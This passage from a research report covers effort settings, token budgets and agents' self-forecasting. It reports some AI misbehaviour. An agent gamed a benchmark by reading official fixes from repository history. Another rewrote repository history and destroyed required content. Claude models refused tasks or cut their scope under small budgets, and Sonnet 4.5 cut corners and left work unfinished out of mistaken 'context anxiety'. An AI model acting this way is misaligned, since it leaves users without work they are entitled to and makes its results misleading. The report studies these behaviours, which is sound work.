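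| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | not offered |

The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at high than at medium. Comparisons between models can also depend heavily on the setting. GPT-6.1 Sol scored well below GPT-6 Astra when both were set to low, but Sol at extra-high scored better than Astra at high.

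Extra effort probably helps most on problems that a model would otherwise get wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave the smaller gpt-oss model 160 problems about inferring the best explanation for something. On the third that people found hardest, the model answered 69.2 percent correctly at high effort and 53.8 percent at low effort. On the easiest third, high effort had no significant advantage.

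A model may still spend more on easy tasks at higher effort levels. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared eight models across their effort levels on maths, science, command-line and programming tasks. To separate waste from useful work, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every level, and found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at extra-high, partly because the number of model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Each call processes the whole history so far, so calls become more expensive as a run gets longer.

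These results are in tension with Anthropic's statement that higher effort generally will not inflate Claude's usage on simple tasks. On the command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at every effort level, its average cost was about three times as high at extra-high as at low. Some of these tasks may have been fairly demanding even though the model solved them at low effort, but the extra spending on them produced no additional successes.

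Turning reasoning off did not always save money either. GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls on tasks instead of 5.4 to reach the same result.

Higher effort also changed how agents spent their time. On a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, on both passed and failed tasks. The extra checking did not always catch mistakes. In one command-line task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at its maximum setting but also rewrote a code repository's history, which removed something the test required it to preserve. It passed the same task at a lower setting.

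Some of the apparent gain from higher effort on the original SWE-Bench Pro may have come from looking up answers. Agents could find the official fixes in some repositories' histories. GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent.

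Models also sometimes fail tasks at a higher effort level that they solved at a lower one. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks when moved from high to extra-high effort but failed eight it had solved before. These losses do not show that the extra effort made the tasks harder for the model, because each agent attempted each task only once per level, and a smaller test with four attempts found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. Sun and colleagues started at the lowest level and raised the effort only after a failed check. Their results were at least as good as those from always using the highest level, but this method requires a reliable way to check the answer.

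An effort setting sometimes changes how much a model reasons without visibly changing its answers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 18 workplace dilemmas, each a choice between two values such as consistency and mercy. They posed each dilemma 40 times at each of the five effort levels and asked for a single-letter answer. The model wrote no reasoning at low or medium effort. It reasoned on 3.3 percent of prompts at high, 11.2 percent at extra-high and 21.8 percent at max.

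Its choices did not detectably change. Won and colleagues measured how consistently the model favoured one side of each dilemma, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time. The average stayed between 0.925 and 0.961 at all five levels. The overall share of answers for option A also stayed close to half, but that is weak evidence because the researchers swapped the order of the options. The model could have firmly changed sides on a few dilemmas, in directions that cancelled out, without affecting either measure.

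The model may have had little need to reason here, since it already answered so consistently without reasoning. Even at max, it skipped reasoning on nearly four-fifths of the prompts, so the experiment gives more evidence about whether the model reasons than about how long it reasons. The setting's effect also depended on other details of the request. When the dilemmas were in Korean and reasoning was explicitly switched on, the same model reasoned on 68.3 percent of prompts at max.

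### Task budgets and the countdown

Anthropic describes effort as controlling depth at each step and a task budget as controlling the total amount of work, which an effort level does not set. The budget is a number that covers everything an agent does in response to a request, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text.

While Claude works, Anthropic's servers insert markers into the conversation showing how many tokens remain. The developer does not see these markers. In Anthropic's example, a developer asks Claude to check a code repository for security problems and gives it a budget of 100,000 tokens.

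| Request | What counts against the budget | Tokens counted | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and a first tool call | 5,000 | About 95,000 |
| 2 | A 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a second tool call | 6,800 | About 88,200 |
| 3 | A 1,200-token tool result, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | About 81,000 |

Text counts toward the budget only once, even if it is resent, so Claude finishes the task after using only 19,000 tokens and stops with most of the budget left.

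If the developer's software shortens the conversation, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary, the server can no longer calculate how much of its budget Claude has used. The developer can then supply the remaining budget. But if the developer keeps lowering that figure while sending the full history, the countdown falls too quickly and Claude finishes earlier than it needs to.

Some models write a countdown themselves. *HRBench* (2026) includes a prompt suggesting that the Seed-OSS model note in its reasoning, "I have used 200 tokens, and there are 800 tokens remaining for use." This count may be wrong because the model generates it as text, whereas the markers from Anthropic's servers reflect an actual count.

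Anthropic calls the task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and says it trains the model to wrap up as it nears the budget. The hard limit on output tokens applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes many requests can exceed its task budget without reaching the hard limit.

### When the stated budget is too small

Anthropic warns developers against setting a task budget that is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a programming task that would take several hours. With so small a budget, Claude may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. If Claude refuses unexpectedly, the company advises raising the budget before changing anything else. It also suggests measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget large enough for 99 percent of those tasks.

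This is evidence that a stated number can change what a model does, because a task budget does not force the model to stop. If Claude declines a task at the outset, it has used almost none of its 20,000 tokens and could have exceeded them if it had started, so the refusal must be a response to the number. Similarly, when a developer's countdown falls too quickly, Claude finishes sooner because it sees a lower number, even though the task and the real limits are unchanged.

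The warning comes from product documentation, though, and Anthropic does not report an experiment behind it. Anthropic also gives no figures for how often Claude refuses, how small a budget has to be before it does, or how the same tasks go without a budget. The behaviour probably occurs, since Anthropic has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, but it could be rare.

Claude could have learned to decline tasks it cannot finish within budget from a reward like Gate-Neg, which Lamb and colleagues tested. Gate-Neg penalises going over budget more than failing within it, so declining such a task is penalised less than attempting it and going over. The documentation does not describe the reward Anthropic used, and Claude may instead have learned from human examples that turning down a job is more helpful than leaving it half done.

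## A placebo-controlled test of telling coding agents their budget

Anthropic's warning about small budgets applies to models it has trained to follow budgets. Many agents run on models without that training, and their developers write a token limit into the prompt. Nabi and colleagues tested whether this helps an agent repair faulty programs. Their study included 5,835 runs, and its main part compared the five conditions set out earlier.

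### How the experiment worked

The main test used 136 short Python functions, each containing a bug. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on each function in four separate runs per condition, for a total of 544 runs per condition. On each turn, the model wrote a complete corrected program. The software ran it against hidden tests and reported only how many passed. The model could make up to ten attempts per run if its budget allowed.

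To set the caps, Nabi and colleagues first ran the model on 28 other functions and recorded how many tokens a first attempt used. They chose 766 tokens as the figure for one attempt and doubled it to get the medium cap of 1,532. The tight cap was meant to cover a single attempt, but 766 tokens were too few to begin on 24 of the functions, so they raised it to 1,000. Before each call, the software set aside 512 tokens for the reply and ended the run if the total might exceed the cap.

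At the medium cap, the budget sentence gave the total as 1,532 tokens and added that "all input and output tokens count toward it." The placebo began "This task is one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations" and ended "run on this system."

| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task | Runs that reached a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 | 136 |
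| Budget stated, not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 | 121 |
| Silent cap | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 | 253 |
| Silent cap with placebo | 60.7% | 602 | 992 | 214 |
| Announced cap | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 | 229 |

In the first two rows, the limit is the undisclosed safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. In the other three, it is the medium cap.

### Why silence is the wrong comparison

The table below gives the differences between conditions in percentage points, each with a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Nabi and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding, so one of them is 0.1 points off what you get by subtracting the figures above.

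| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cap minus baseline | −20.0 | −25.0 to −15.4 |
| Announced cap minus silent cap | +4.4 | +0.7 to +8.1 |
| Placebo with cap minus silent cap | +7.2 | +4.0 to +10.5 |
| Announced cap minus placebo with cap | −2.8 | −6.2 to +0.7 |
| Unenforced budget minus baseline | +2.9 | +0.7 to +5.1 |

The cap itself had by far the largest effect. It lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. Much of that saving came from stopping unsuccessful runs earlier. In the baseline, 144 runs failed, and 136 of them ran until they reached the ceiling. Under the caps, every failed run ended at the cap.

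Telling the agent its budget helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence. Compared with the silent cap, the announced cap raised success by 4.4 points, with an interval that excludes zero, but the placebo raised it by 7.2 points. The gain came from adding text, and a developer who compared only the announced and silent caps would wrongly attribute it to the budget.

Before running the comparison between announcement and placebo, Nabi and colleagues chose it as their main test and decided that a difference below 10 points would be too small to matter in practice. The result was −2.8 points, which is consistent with a small harm or almost no effect, but not with a useful benefit.

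Runs with the unenforced budget used 8 percent fewer tokens on average than the baseline, but this may only reflect their higher success rate. Fifteen fewer runs reached the ceiling, which takes close to 40,000 tokens. Avoiding fifteen such runs out of 544 would lower the average by roughly 1,000 tokens, more than the actual difference of 807. The study also had no placebo without a cap, so the extra 2.9 points of success could be another effect of adding a sentence rather than of stating a budget.

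### Other caps, wordings and a countdown

At the tight cap of 1,000 tokens, the agent solved 57.4 percent of tasks with no added sentence, 61.5 percent with the placebo and 57.4 percent with the announcement. Announcing the cap was 4.2 points worse than the placebo, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2. Nabi and colleagues ran this test because results on a smaller set of 18 programs had suggested a 7.4-point benefit from announcing a tight cap, but the larger test did not find that benefit. The result is only weak evidence that the announcement did harm, because the interval narrowly excludes zero and this was one of several secondary comparisons, one of which can easily look significant by chance.

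They also tried other ways of communicating the medium cap, with 138 runs of each.

| What the agent read | Solved |
|---|---|
| The budget, plus an instruction to plan and stay within it | 56.5% |
| The budget, plus a warning that exceeding it ends the attempt | 54.3% |
| A lower budget that allowed for the 512-token reserve | 58.7% |
| A countdown on every turn | 58.0% |
| A neutral line about a log entry on every turn | 58.7% |

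None of these did noticeably better than the plain announcement, and the countdown did no better than its placebo, the line about the log. But the samples are too small to rule out differences of several points.

The model may have seen some of these well-known exercises in training. When the researchers gave the functions unfamiliar names, success without a cap fell from 77.2 to 59.8 percent on a sample of 46 tasks. Announcing the cap then led to slightly more success than the placebo, 38.0 percent against 34.8, although it had led to less on the same tasks with their original names, 54.3 percent against 61.4. The reversal may be noise, since the renamed tasks had only 92 runs per condition, but it is another reason to be cautious about the apparent harm from announcing the cap.

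### How far the result reaches

The model had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed it to run on ordinary processors. It is much weaker than the models behind leading commercial agents. A second, smaller model solved 11.1 percent of tasks without a cap and none in 108 runs with one, so the researchers could not use it to tell whether an announcement helps. Nabi and colleagues had planned to run their main test on a leading commercial model working on whole code repositories, but they could not afford it.

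The task also left the agent little to plan. It had no files to search or tools to choose between, and every turn required a complete program. The budget covered only about two attempts, so the agent could use its knowledge of the budget only to write shorter replies. More tokens did not clearly help at this scale either. When the agent was not told its cap, it solved 57.4 percent of tasks with 1,000 tokens and 53.5 percent with 1,532. If about 50 percent more tokens made no difference, knowing the budget was unlikely to make one. An agent with a budget for fifty actions has more to plan, such as when to stop exploring and start writing.

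The placebo may not have been neutral, because it mentioned an evaluation, which may make a model work more carefully. Suppose that mention accounted for 5 of the placebo's 7.2 points. A neutral sentence would then have added only 2.2 points, less than the budget sentence's 4.4. But even if a neutral sentence had no effect, the budget sentence would still have added only 4.4 points more than saying nothing, well short of 10. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo wording for the prompt and propose trying many.

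### Budget trackers for agents that use tools

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that budget information can help. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, gave agents an enforced limit on the number of tool calls. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and the number remaining.

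They first tested the tracker on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with up to 100 uses of each tool. It improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Later tests covered customer-service conversations and the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The results below are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

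| Task | Model | Limit on calls | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8 | 55.5 |
| Customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Software bugs | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| Software bugs | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0 | 70.0 |

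The gain of 18.6 points on software bugs is much larger than anything in the program-repair experiment. The agents made about 46 calls on average with or without the tracker, so the tracker did not change how much they worked. Without the tracker, raising the limit from 50 calls to 60 increased success from 36.8 to 53.2 percent, almost as much as the tracker did. Many runs must therefore have been within a few calls of success when the software stopped them. An agent that can see it has five calls left can skip a last round of exploring and finish the fix.

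Without the tracker, the web-search agents had the different problem of leaving much of their budget unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100, because it usually stopped once it had a plausible answer or concluded it was stuck. Liu and colleagues argue that such agents follow one fixed strategy regardless of their budget. With the tracker, the model did about as well with a limit of 10 uses per tool as it did with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at roughly two-thirds of the cost.

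But besides the count, the prompt for the search agents also included advice on how to use the budget. With at least 70 percent left, the agent should send three to five varied searches at once. Below 30 percent, it should send one focused search, and below 10 percent it should make another call only if absolutely essential. The coding agents received an adapted version of this advice. Liu and colleagues compared the tracker and advice with a prompt that had neither, and they ran no placebo, so their results cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the advice or the extra text.

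In the customer-service test, agents with a limit of 50 calls used fewer than seven per conversation, so the limit could hardly have affected them. Their scores were still 4.2 points higher with the tracker. Chance, the advice or the added text could explain that gain, but help managing a scarce budget could not. The same explanations could also account for much of the gain of 1.0 to 2.6 points on web search. They are less convincing for the gain of 18.6 points on software bugs, where the limit was clearly stopping runs.

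In a similar test, a live token counter without the spending plan did not noticeably change success or spending. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* used the same set of software bugs and the same minimal agent software as Liu and colleagues, with GPT-5.4 as the main model. Each task had a 50,000-token budget, and the prompt showed a running count and warned that exceeding the budget would fail the task. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. Marking the agents down for using more tokens made no difference either. When Ramp added a tool for requesting a larger budget, no agent used it in over 5,000 turns.

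Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents cannot control their own, and it does not publish the success rates behind this comparison. Still, the two results are compatible, because Ramp counted tokens while Liu and colleagues counted tool calls. An agent can plan in tool calls because it knows that running the tests takes one, but it cannot easily predict how many tokens the test output will add. Nabi and colleagues raise the same possibility and suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on actions. The spending plan may also have mattered, because it gave the agent instructions for using the number.

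Agents that can check their remaining budget don't always act on it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to label millions of items, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens. That was far too little to read every item with a large model, so the agents had to find a method that used fewer tokens. They could check their remaining budget at any time and were told that the software would end the run at the limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs reached the limit, and eight of those had not produced the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it should watch its budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

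Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the budget still stated but no longer enforced. Some scores rose a lot, such as Claude Opus 5's average on detecting AI-written text, which went from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of any such improvement is luck, because the researchers repeated only runs that had gone badly. The agents also had problems other than poor budgeting. With the reruns included, 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of what the same model scored when it answered a sample of items one by one, compared with 48 before.

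### Can agents forecast their own spending?

Planning also depends on predicting how much work the rest of the task will take, and Ramp's study offers a hint that this prediction is the hard part. Ramp asked six models to decide whether a stalled coding agent should get more tokens, on a set of tasks half of which would succeed if the agent continued. Given a summary of the work so far, the models decided correctly 49 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Ramp told them each task's actual chance of success, all six were right every time.

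Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 software bugs before starting repairs, though the models could look through the code first. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match in pattern. All eight models tended to underestimate, especially the tokens they would read rather than write. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many.

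Some of this error is unavoidable, because a forecast made at the start can't anticipate how a particular run will go. Bai and colleagues ran each repair four times, and the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to forecast agents' spending. At the start of a software repair, its best guess for GPT-5.4 was off by 144,000 tokens on average. The agent's own guess was only slightly worse, off by 152,000.

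The agents were much worse at judging how uncertain their guesses were. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a range that should contain the true total 90 percent of the time. The agents' ranges contained it 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for the trained program's ranges, largely because the agents' ranges were less than half as wide. An agent that plans around such a narrow range will often run out of tokens unexpectedly.

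Models have some information in their internal states about how much they are about to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used a simple linear formula to estimate the remaining length of an answer from those states, and did better than statistical baselines. When the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. This applies to single answers, whereas an agent's total also depends on what its tools return, which its internal states at the start cannot contain.

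Forecasts made during a run could be more useful, because the agent has seen how the task is going. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. For every turn, they then replayed the run up to that point and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

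Models that were better at the tasks were not much better at these forecasts. The paper reports that success correlated at about 0.35 both with how often a model's range contained the true cost and with how well it judged whether a task was still feasible, so differences in success account for only around 12 percent of the variation in each. On the search questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8 percent to 71.1), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1 percent to 36.5). A more capable model than the one Nabi and colleagues used would therefore not necessarily make better use of an announced budget.

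In all four settings, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still labelled the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and most of the switch to labelling it infeasible came in the final fifth. This delay fits the baseline runs in the program-repair experiment, where nearly every failure continued to the 40,000-token ceiling.

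Even these late warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The calculation uses recorded runs, and requesting a forecast on every turn would use additional tokens. The method also relies on the surrounding software to request the forecasts and stop the runs. None of the agents used the forecasts in its own work.

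Training improves models' judgement of whether they can finish a task more than their estimates of the resources they will use. After training on examples from the box-pushing puzzle, a small Qwen model judged whether it could still finish with about 90 percent accuracy, up from 25.5 percent. The ranges it predicted for its resource use also improved, but after further reinforcement learning they contained the true figure only 47 percent of the time. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models between the puzzle and the search questions, the models kept 17 to 36 percent of their forecasting score.

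## Models that give up because they think they will run out of tokens

Most of those agents underestimated how many tokens they would need. A model can also make the opposite mistake and cut its work short because it expects to run out, even though it has plenty of tokens left. Developers informally call this context anxiety. The term refers only to behaviour, meaning that the model writes that it is short of tokens or acts as if it were.

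The term comes from Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, which rebuilt its product around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the model improved planning by 18 percent, but that its unfamiliar behaviour made Cognition rethink how Devin works. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it neared the end of its context window. When it estimated that it was almost out of space, it cut corners or left tasks unfinished, even if ample space remained. Cognition wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left", and that these wrong estimates were very precise.

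Hurrying makes sense near a real limit, so the problem was the model's estimate of how many tokens it had left. Cognition switched on a version of the model with a window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model stopped taking shortcuts.

Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens. With an ordinary window of 200,000, it has 50,000 left. With the larger window it appears to have 850,000 left, although Cognition's cap still allows only 50,000 more. The larger window adds no usable space, so it would not have removed the shortcuts if a real shortage had caused them. In the terms of the program-repair experiment, Cognition kept the enforced cap and changed the model's information about how much space it had.

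The evidence is limited. Cognition had tested the model for only a few days when it announced the new Devin, and the million-token mode may have differed from the ordinary one in other ways. It is also unclear where the wrong estimates came from, since Sonnet 4.5 automatically receives updates on how many tokens it has left.

Anthropic met the same behaviour when it built software for agents that work for hours. Such software usually relies on compaction, which replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Compaction was not enough with Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Compaction frees space, so its failure to fix the problem is another sign that a lack of space was not the cause. But agents also lose track of what they are doing as the window fills,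 and a fresh start helps with that too, so the improvement may not have come only from easing the model's concern about running out of tokens.

The behaviour did not last long in Anthropic's models. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic, reports that it was gone when the company ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, and that the fresh starts had become "dead weight".

### The dispute over shrinking reasoning

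A few months before Cognition's report, researchers had argued about a similar pattern in puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on increasingly difficult versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

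To move n disks, the solver has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives

minimum moves = 2^n − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, although the method never changes.

As the puzzles got harder, models including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first reasoned for longer. Close to the point where their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, they started reasoning for less time, although they could use up to 64,000 tokens and were using far fewer. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a built-in limit on how far their effort scales with difficulty.

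*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the models were declining to write out very long answers. In someone else's rerun of the Hanoi puzzle, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A scoring program marks that as a failure, as it would a wrong move.

Lawsen's revised argument is that the models may have misjudged their own output limits and stopped too soon. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen attributed the collapse in accuracy to the actual limit. That version assumed models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at around seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models write the list only once. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is then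 enough for about 12 disks, but most models had collapsed before nine, where the list needs only about 5,000 tokens.

A single quoted sentence is weak evidence for that claim about what a model believes. A model that avoids making an answer "too long" may be doing so for the reader's sake, not because of its own token limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on two of the puzzles, instead interprets the drop in tokens as a sign that models implicitly recognised they could not finish. Small errors could also explain the wrong answers. By Lawsen's own arithmetic, a model that gets 99.99 percent of tokens right has a less than 37 percent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error.

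Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could have carried out all 32,767 moves without a mistake, because a computer running the program would generate the moves.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is more clear-cut. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, so a model is right to give up early. Shojaee and colleagues still scored every attempt at these versions as a failure.

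### Counting complaints about length

In *Lost in Context* (2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure how often models fail for this reason. They gave six reasoning models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, leaving out 9 and 11 to save resources. They set 30 problems at each size and varied the peg labels so that models could not repeat a memorised answer. Technical errors reduced the total to 1,585 attempts.

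Igbinedion and colleagues then had a separate language model read the reasoning in each attempt and count statements that the final answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out in full. They classed a failure as driven by anxiety if the attempt contained any such statement, and attributed the other failures to lack of capability.

| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Average accuracy |
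|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash complained least in its failed attempts but also had the lowest accuracy, so a model that seldom complains is not necessarily better at the puzzle. Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with, also seldom complained in its failed attempts. Both findings can be right, because Cognition watched an agent fill its context window over a long job, whereas here the model wrote a single answer.

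To estimate what the complaints cost, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy = baseline + β × anxiety + model effect + disk effect + error

The model effect accounts for some models being better than others, and the disk effect accounts for larger puzzles being harder. β is the remaining difference in accuracy between attempts with and without a complaint. It was −0.153, meaning that attempts with a complaint were 15.3 percentage points less accurate with the model and disk effects held fixed. In a similar formula for the length of correct answers, those with a complaint were about 2,300 tokens (54 percent) longer.

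### Did the complaints cause the failures?

Igbinedion and colleagues interpret these differences as harm caused by anxiety. But they did not control which attempts contained a complaint, so the complaint and the failure may share a cause. For example, a model that has lost track of the disks may both get the answer wrong and write that the answer is too long to write out.

The formula removes only part of this problem, because it assumes that a given number of disks lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Going from six disks to eight lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 85 to 29 percent, but o4-mini's only from 95 to 61. R1 also had far more failures with complaints, so the formula could attribute to complaints some of the accuracy that R1 lost because it reached its limit sooner.

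The extra length of the correct answers is similarly hard to interpret. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention length, so long reasoning could cause the complaints rather than the reverse. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, correct answers with a complaint were shorter than those without. Complaints went with lower accuracy in both tasks, but the 54 percent difference in length appeared only for Hanoi. The paper still describes the grid results as mirroring the Hanoi ones.

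The proposed mechanism is that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. Igbinedion and colleagues report that estimates were 24 percent too high in attempts with a complaint and 19 percent too low in the others. However, they collected these estimates afterwards, by showing the model its finished answer without the reasoning and asking how many tokens it contained. A model's error in estimating the length of an existing text may differ from its error in predicting the length of a solution before starting. Also, if the model had given up partway, the text it was shown was not a full solution.

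An error of 24 percent is also too small to explain most cases of giving up. An eight-disk answer takes about 3,300 tokens for the models other than Claude, and overestimating it by 24 percent gives about 4,100. The models' output limits were 60,000 tokens or more. A model would have to badly underestimate its limit to give up on that puzzle for lack of space, and the researchers did not ask models to estimate their limits. The error matters only at 12 disks, where it raises the estimate from about 53,000 tokens to 66,000.

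It is unclear whether the complaints about running out of tokens were wrong. The paper states that even the hardest puzzles fit within each model's limit, but the figures in its appendix contradict this for Claude. Writing one move takes about 25 tokens for the Claude models, which divide text differently, and about 13 for most of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 13 per move | Tokens at 25 per move | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
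|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 403 | 775 | 93–100% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,651 | 3,175 | 52–83% |
| 8 | 255 | 3,315 | 6,375 | 22–61% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13,299 | 25,575 | 3–22% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 53,235 | 102,375 | 0–4% |

Both Claude models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, but a 12-disk answer would take about 102,000. A Claude output stating that the model could not write out the answer was therefore correct. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had a limit of 60,000 tokens, which would leave fewer than 7,000 for reasoning if the reasoning counted toward the same limit.

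This matters more for one Claude model than for the other. About a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures came at 12 disks, judging by the paper's accuracy figures. Even if every one of those included a justified complaint, more than half of its remaining failures would still contain one. Sonnet 4.5 had only about eight failures with complaints, and all of them could have come at 12 disks. (The accuracy figures have an oddity of their own. They put R1 at 99 percent with four disks, which is impossible with 30 problems, so the table must either include more attempts than the paper describes or contain errors.)

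The detector is another source of uncertainty. It can find only worries that a model writes down, so it misses a model that stops early without comment. It also counts a remark that listing 1,023 moves would be impractical, though this may be a judgement about what is useful to the reader. Three people labelled a sample of 50 attempts, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A panel of six language models agreed with the human consensus at 0.42. It flagged 21.2 percent of the attempts that people considered free of anxiety and missed 20 percent of those that people thought showed it. The main results relied on a single judge model. Random mistakes by that judge would make the accuracy gap look smaller than it is, but a tendency to flag long, struggling attempts too readily would make it look larger.

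A more direct test would change what the model believes about its output space, as Cognition's remedy did. Researchers could tell the model its true output limit in a random half of the attempts and give it a placebo sentence in the other half. If false beliefs about space cause the failures, the model should abandon fewer puzzles when told the limit.

### Retraining a model on calmer reasoning

In their one real intervention, Igbinedion and colleagues trained the smaller gpt-oss model on reasoning that had led to correct Hanoi solutions and contained no detected complaint. Some came from stronger models and some from the gpt-oss model itself. They trained it only on the reasoning, not the lists of moves, and only on puzzles with an even number of disks, then tested it on puzzles with an odd number.

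As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without removing the complaints. This comparison matters because training on correct solutions could improve a model whether or not anxiety affects its performance.

| Test | Original model | Trained without complaints | Trained on all correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
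| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

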